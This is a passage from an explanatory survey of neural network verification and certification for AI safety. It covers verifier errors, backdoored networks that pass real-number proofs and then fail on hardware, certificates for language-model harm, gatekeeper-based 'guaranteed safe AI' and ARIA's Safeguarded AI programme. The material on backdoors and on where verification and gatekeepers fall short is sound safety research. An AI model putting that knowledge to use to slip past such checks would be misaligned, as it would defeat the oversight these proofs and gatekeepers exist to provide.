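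Marabou also ran without some of its optimisations, because the checker can't yet handle bounds that Marabou derives directly from the ReLUs. The theorem covers only the problem as the checker receives it, so a mistake in preprocessing, or in translating the network or the specification into that problem, would go undetected. A valid proof also wouldn't expose every backdoor in *No Soundness in the Real World*, because some, including the hardest to detect, stay inactive in the real-number network that the proof describes.

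### Verification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have put most of their effort into faster algorithms and too little into the languages and interfaces around them. They identify five problems and mark which existing tools address each one, at least in part:

| Problem | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications without a precise meaning | yes | yes | no | no |
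| Embedding gap | yes | no | no | no |
| Implementation gap | no | yes | yes | no |
| Results without proof certificates | no | no | yes | no |
| Training separate from verification | yes | no | no | no |

No tool covers all five, and the competition's winner covers none. The paper is a position piece whose authors include developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou, so the choice of problems suits their tools. However, the table also shows what those tools lack.

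The Edinburgh group has worked on four of the five problems. Vehicle addresses the meaning of specifications, the embedding gap and training, and the Imandra checker makes Marabou's certificates more reliable. But these tools do not yet form one chain of proof, because Vehicle accepts Marabou's answers without checking a certificate. The group's tools help least with the implementation gap.

Cordeiro and colleagues' ideal solution is a single language with dependent types, which let a developer state detailed properties of a program and have the compiler check them. The developer could then write the training code, the network and the specification together. If the specification required real-number arithmetic, the compiler would reject a network that used floating-point numbers, and the developer would have to prove the property for floating-point arithmetic instead.

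The researchers concede that few people would give up their current tools for such a language. In the short term, they favour keeping separate tools but formally describing what each one accepts and guarantees, with certificates where possible. They believe this would address every problem on the list except the implementation gap.

### Verifier errors and wrong specifications

One can fairly object that this work addresses a minor risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad specification leaves one in 20 certified systems unsafe, while a verifier error does so in one in 1,000. A perfect checker would then reduce the share of unsafe systems only from about 5.1% to 5%. Bad specifications are easy to find. The vancomycin controller could satisfy its specification by giving patients almost no drug, and annotators rejected the labels of at least a fifth of the sampled paraphrases of robot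 questions. A proof checker would accept a valid proof in either case.

All 113 of Marabou's answers were right, which fits this view. But this is a small sample from one family of networks, and it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6%. Verifier errors are also not always independent, since a single bug in a popular verifier could affect every product that relies on it.

The objection is much weaker when somebody else supplies the network. A company that trains its own classifier has little reason to expect a sum like 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ in it, and would probably gain more from rechecking the specification than from using an exact proof checker. But a company that downloads a classifier can't rule out that someone designed it to pass verification and then fail, and a certificate that assumes real-number arithmetic doesn't protect against that. The company would at least need to test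 the network on the hardware, software and batch sizes it plans to use, though these tests could still miss a backdoor triggered only by a rare order of additions.

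## What local robustness certificates say about general-purpose AI systems

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, does many tasks that its developers did not fix in advance. Most certificates in this field concern a network with one narrow task, such as reading a road sign or steering a car. Certificates of that kind would show that a general-purpose system is safe only if five premises held:

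1. Developers can write down harm as a condition on inputs and outputs.
2. The certified regions cover the inputs that the system meets in use, including hostile ones.
3. An answer that stays the same under small changes is also a correct answer.
4. Verifiers can handle networks as large as today's language models.
5. The proof covers the whole system, including the random choice of words, outside tools and long conversations.

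Faster verifiers would mainly help with verifying larger networks. They would not define harm or show whether a stable answer is correct.

### Writing harm as a condition

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define harm as a set of replies. They require that once the opening of a reply is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. This suits a harm such as printing somebody's password, which no later sentence can take back, but it is a poor fit for a reply that quotes a dangerous medical claim in its first sentence and refutes it in the second.

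Nobody can list all the harmful replies, so the researchers rely on an "oracle" that judges whether each reply is harmful. The oracle can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In three of their tests, it counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. Such a list would flag a safety warning that mentioned a term and miss a dangerous reply that used other words. A trained classifier would probably do better, but it is a neural network that also makes mistakes, and the guarantee would then concern whatever it flags.

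Some harms depend on facts outside the text. The same description of a flaw in a web server can help the owner repair it or an attacker break in, so no condition on the text can separate the two cases. Harm can also build up over several replies, each harmless on its own. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the properties people want from language models often come from human ethics, which is not formal. They describe local robustness as a "toy" specification that is of little value for systems with so many public uses.

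Developers can state exact requirements for preventing other harms. For example, a reply must not contain a certain customer's email address, or a program must not write outside its own memory. The premise therefore holds for part of what people mean by safety.

### Inputs that no region contains

In most research on image classifiers, an attacker starts from a real photograph and changes it slightly. A chatbot user doesn't have to stay close to any original text, so a developer can only assume that the user's input will fall within a region around a stored prompt.

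*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how narrow these regions can be. In the main experiments, the regions contain every message within five character edits of a reference message. A certificate around "Can I swim here?" would not cover "Is swimming allowed in this place?", or vice versa, because the second question is 18 characters longer and therefore at least 18 edits away. Liu and colleagues state that real attacks work by changing the meaning of messages and that their formal guarantee does not extend to such attacks.

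Larger regions built from paraphrases did only somewhat better, since the boxes that the Edinburgh group verified left out most variants of its robot questions. A general-purpose system also receives requests unlike anything in any dataset, so its operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use, is much harder to estimate than a traffic-sign classifier's.

The premise is more reasonable where something physical limits the input, which is not the case for a chat window. If a sensor has a known maximum error, as in the car example, each reading is within a fixed distance of the true value, and a certificate for that distance covers every reading the network can receive.

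### Certified but wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate gives a safe distance to the nearest input with a different label, without showing which of the two labels is correct. They therefore object to the usual description of a certificate as giving a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Their simplest example is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Suppose its developer uses randomised smoothing, here with random noise added to the input. If the most common label has probability a and the runner-up has probability b, the certified radius is

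r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the example, a is 0.75 for every input. If b is 0.25 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.34 everywhere. All inputs are certified, and the classifier is useless.

An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. For example, a classifier might wrongly label numbers between 0.2 and 0.4 as B when the correct label for everything from 0 to 0.5 is A. If an attacker changes 0.15 to 0.30, the input goes from a correct label with a safe radius of 0.05 to a wrong label with a safe radius of 0.1. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may often have smaller certificates, because they tend to lie near a boundary, but point out that no theory guarantees this.

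The certificate is more informative if the developer knows how far an attacker can move an input. If the limit is 0.08, the certificate of 0.1 at 0.30 proves that the network also gave the original input label B, so the attack did not cause the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues grant this point but add that the prediction is still incorrect.

Certificates are also more useful when somebody knows the correct labels. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 800 of those have a certificate for distance ε. An attacker who can change each image by at most ε can make the classifier fail on at most 200 of the 1,000. Researchers often report this kind of figure, and it is a sound way to compare classifiers. In use, however, new images have no labels, and misclassified images can also have certificates, so the developer cannot tell from a certificate whether the classifier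 has labelled an image correctly.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is dependable information for a deployed system, and it could be a reason to refer an input to a person. This conclusion seems too strong for a sensor with a known error, but about right for a system whose users can enter anything. The researchers also worry that developers who trust a guarantee may drop other protections, and recommend that only people with trusted access to a model see its certificates.

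Like the constant classifier, a chatbot that answers "yes" to every question is robust to any change of wording. One that refuses every request is just as robust and never writes anything harmful, but nobody would use it. A good chatbot has to change its answer when a small edit changes the question's meaning, which is close to what La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wanted from semantic robustness.

### The size of language models

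Researchers at Liverpool considered early on whether verification could be applied to language models. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 370 works, many of them about earlier kinds of network. They grouped the methods into testing and evaluation, verification, monitoring in use, and regulation. They judged that white-box methods, which take a network's weights as input, would not work well in practice on language models, which by then commonly had more than 10 billion parameters. They recommended black-box methods, which only observe what the model does. They also found that most research at the time aimed to identify weaknesses, with little systematic work on verifying that a model was safe.

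The survey dates from the first year of ChatGPT and its models are long out of date, but later researchers reached the same conclusion about white-box methods. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that these methods do not scale and that their bounds become too loose to be useful. They add that companies do not release the weights of many leading models, and that designs change so quickly that a verifier written for one architecture may not suit the next.

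Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the largest transformers in the 2025 verification competition. When Kezins and colleagues analysed a guardrail classifier built on that model, their proof covered only the last layer.

### From one network to a whole system

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program draws one at random. The usual definition of robustness fits this process poorly because it requires only that the top choice stay the same. Suppose a small change to a prompt leaves the most likely first word of the reply at 60% but raises the probability of a word that begins a harmful reply from 0.1% to 1%. The network still counts as robust, even though the harmful opening has become ten times as likely.

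A system that uses tools to search the web or run programs reads text that was not in the user's message, and a region around that message does not include this text. Its outputs may also be actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, whose effects depend on the state of other software.

Long conversations weaken a guarantee even when it holds for every single message. If the model is certain to stay safe with probability at least p in each turn, whatever has happened before, the guarantee for k turns is pᵏ. For p = 0.95, Liu and colleagues calculate:

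| Turns | Guaranteed probability that the whole conversation stays safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

A developer who needs 0.9 could allow only two turns. These are lower bounds, so the model may do much better. But Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound exists without further assumptions, because a system whose turns are independent draws would fail at exactly this rate.

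Liu and colleagues' main remedy is an assumption they call safety persistence. After each turn, the model's state is some distance, or margin, from the nearest unsafe state. Persistence means that with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of that margin, whatever a permitted attacker does. The guarantee for k turns is then βᵏ, which they present as an improvement when β is greater than p.

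By Liu and colleagues' own definitions, β cannot be greater than the true value of p. Every turn that keeps the margin is also a safe turn, so safe turns must be at least as likely. If the worst-case chance of a safe turn is 0.95, the chance of a turn that is safe *and* keeps its margin cannot be 0.98 in every state. A larger β can therefore help only when the certified value of p is below its true value. Liu and colleagues could in theory derive β from Lipschitz constants, but they note that this calculation often gives 0. In their experiments they estimate β by sampling, so the resulting bound is only as reliable as the estimate.

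Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested with 100 trials for each setting. They stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the combined bound required, even under attacks outside the certified region. These results are consistent with the bound, but 100 trials cannot establish what the worst possible attacker would achieve.

### Bounding the chance of a harmful reply

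Nazeri and colleagues (Oxford, Birmingham and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They provide two kinds of bound, and the difference between them is very important for safety.

The upper bound comes from sampling. If none of n independent replies is harmful, then with 95% confidence the probability of harm is at most

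1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If no harmful replies are observed, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply is 0.264 after 12 replies and 0.038 after 95. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about 3.7 million replies, none of them harmful.

The lower bound needs no confidence level. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch is a choice of the next token and has a known probability. Suppose 10% of replies begin with "Sure", and 2% of those go on to a particular harmful phrase. Then at least 0.2% of all replies are harmful (10% × 2%), whatever the rest of the tree contains. The bound can only rise as the program finds more harmful branches.

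An upper bound of the same quality would be far harder to compute. If the program has explored branches that hold only 30% of the probability and found them harmless, the other 70% could still be harmful. A proof of safety would have to cover almost the entire tree, which has about 10⁶⁰¹ full-length branches for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and replies of 128 tokens.

The table shows four tests, each with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. The ranges cover several settings for the randomness of the model's output.

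| Model | Prompt | Statistical upper bound | Best proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.247–0.284 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 0.038–0.052 | 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.092–0.094 | 4.31 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.086–0.119 | 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies in any of these tests, so a tester relying on it with the same budget would have missed what the lower bounds revealed. For the last prompt, the probability of a reply that is harmful by the oracle's standard lies between about one in 750,000 and roughly one in ten, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude.

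Nazeri and colleagues call their method a framework for safety certification. Its sound half can show that a model fails a strict requirement, but not that it meets one. The sampled half can support a claim of safety, with a stated confidence, for one prompt and one setting. The researchers plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

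Lumos, a programming language from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, already works with distributions. A developer describes a set of scenarios as a graph whose nodes might be road layouts, weather conditions or questions in a conversation. The program randomly samples parts of the graph, turns each into a prompt and checks the model's response. It then uses the number of acceptable responses to compute a range for the probability of acceptable behaviour, usually with 95% confidence.

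Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that takes both images and text, as a driving assistant. For right turns in rain, they found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. In a privacy test on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, they found at least a 24% chance that the model would reveal private email information under prompts designed to obtain it. For this second test, a separate verifier, Beaver, bounds the probability of a leak over all the model's replies to each sampled prompt, and Lumos then generalises statistically to the whole distribution of prompts.

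The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on models of any size, and it can cover tool use or conversations with several turns if the developer's program includes them. But the result depends completely on the chosen distribution. Suppose a driving test combines three kinds of weather with four manoeuvres, and every combination is equally likely. Right turns in rain are then one scenario in twelve. A model that failed 90% of those and handled everything else perfectly would have an overall failure rate of 7.5%. It would meet a requirement of 90% safe responses and still be dangerous in rainy cities.

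Chaudhary and colleagues argue that occasional failures are inevitable over such a large space of inputs, and that statistical certificates are therefore the strongest guarantees available for real systems. This fairly describes what researchers can currently do with a large commercial model. Whether such a guarantee is enough depends on the harm. A shop may accept that its chatbot gives a wrong delivery date once in 1,000 conversations. For a harm that must happen less than once in a billion requests, a statistical certificate would need billions of samples, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every update. These certificates also assume that prompts are drawn at random, whereas a hostile user chooses them deliberately.

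### Checking text as the model writes it

Some requirements concern the order of events in a text, for example that a reply never mentions a patient's name, or that a warning eventually appears. Gross and colleagues check such requirements with LLMChecker, a probabilistic model checking tool that treats each partial text as a state and each next token as a step to a new state. The user supplies a function that assigns a whole number to each text, such as a count of male and female words, and asks for the probability that the number ever reaches a given value.

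The full set of states would be far too large, so LLMChecker keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or until it has a maximum number of tokens. Gross and colleagues found that the language model Gemma needs only three tokens on average to reach 90%. They also applied the tool to Llama, Mistral and BERT.

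With three tokens per step, a ten-token continuation has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, which a computer can handle. But if the tool keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, the texts it has examined account for only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total probability after ten steps, and 12% after 20. The tool assigns the rest to a final state that it does not explore. If it reports a probability of 0 for biased text after ten tokens, the true probability could therefore be as high as 65%.

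Gross and colleagues correctly describe their results as exact for the bounded process. A developer could restrict the model in the product to the tokens the tool examined. The results would then hold for the model in use, but still only for one starting text and a few dozen tokens at most.

### Verified components around a language model

Many developers may not need a proof about the language model itself. Suppose an assistant can pay bills from a bank account, and a small program between the model and the bank refuses any payment that would bring the day's total above £500. A developer can verify this program by ordinary methods. The limit then holds whatever the model requests, even if its input contains hostile text, as long as the model has no other route to the account.

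This follows the same plan as the car example in Vehicle, where a property of one component was enough to prove a property of the whole. It avoids the problems of network size and random sampling because the proof does not refer to the network. The specification still has to be right. If the program limited each payment to £500 instead of the day's total, 100 payments could remove £50,000 without breaking the rule. Even with the daily limit, the assistant could send £400 to a fraudster.

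There is good evidence that verified components can withstand attack. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme. Its formally verified software, which included the operating system core seL4, held up under sustained attempts to break into real systems, among them a manned helicopter. In the past, the work of writing such proofs grew too fast with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI systems to change this by writing the proofs, which a small trusted program can then check.

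### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed extending this idea to everything an AI system does in some domain, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system's actions would meet the specification in that world model. A "gatekeeper" lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof.

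Suppose an AI system controls a large battery. The specification requires the charge to stay between 10 and 90 units, and the world model allows for unplanned flows of up to 5 units in either direction per step. The charge is now 80. If the AI proposes to add 8 units, the worst case is 80 + 8 + 5 = 93, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. If it proposes to add 4, the worst case is 89, so the gatekeeper allows it. This check does not depend on how the AI chose the number or how large its network is.

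For longer periods, checking one step at a time may not be enough, and a proof can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step and so shows that a system settles down. Suppose a voltage has drifted x units from its target, and in the next step the error becomes 1.2x − c, where c is a controller's correction. Using the size of the error as the Lyapunov function, the error shrinks from a positive x if

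0.2x < c < 2.2x.

If the controller is a small neural network, a verifier such as Marabou could try to prove this for every x in a range such as 0.1 to 1. Here a certificate supports a safety claim, because the condition describes what the controller should do, not only that its output should stay the same. Ammann notes that finding a complete proof for a neural network that runs a power grid may not be feasible, and suggests training a second network to act as the Lyapunov function, since checking such a function is much easier than finding one.

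One objection is that the proof depends on the world model. If a storm causes an unplanned flow of 8 units, the battery in the example rises to 92 after an action that the gatekeeper approved. Engineers can measure batteries well enough to choose a safe margin, but proving that an email will not mislead anyone would require a comparable model of a human reader, which nobody has. Defenders can answer that the proposal only has to cover domains with good models, such as energy and transport. That answer is convincing for those domains, but it excludes the chatbot and assistant uses that make a system general-purpose.

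Writing the specification is also difficult, and it becomes more important as proofs improve. Ammann observes that when machines do the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to inspect them. A proof also cannot settle any disagreement among affected groups about which risks are acceptable.

A third difficulty is political. A gatekeeper protects only against systems that run behind it, so the proposal depends on companies and governments to keep powerful AI from running without one.

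### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is testing these ideas in a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI. It has been running since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple, and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through gatekeepers.

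Two of the application projects that ARIA funded in 2025 came from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead a project on AI that analyses business processes. They use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker whose input language LLMChecker also uses. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster work on SAGEflex, in which many AI agents would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have not adopted such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees.

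ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team for the main £18m grant. The money went to the mathematical tools instead.

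ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the applications strand would turn mainly to cybersecurity and that a planned second round for physical systems would not take place. First-round projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended. The strand was originally meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than an open chat service. ARIA now believes the pace of progress has disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

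Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by helping AI agents produce verified software for critical systems. This aim retreats considerably from the original claim about how every powerful AI system should operate, although ARIA says its belief in the programme's vision has not changed.

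Researchers from the groups behind neural network verification remain involved in ARIA's programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project by Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey on quantitative logic for verified machine learning, which continues the work behind the Edinburgh group's training losses. It also lists an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate, one of Nazeri's co-authors. An Edinburgh project on the programme's core mathematical representation, led by Ohad Kammar, has closed.

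On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA was by December 2026 inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise take too much work. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner tries to break each system they verify. Applicants must state the threats and assumptions that each proof covers. The proofs apply to the finished software, whichever AI model helped write it.
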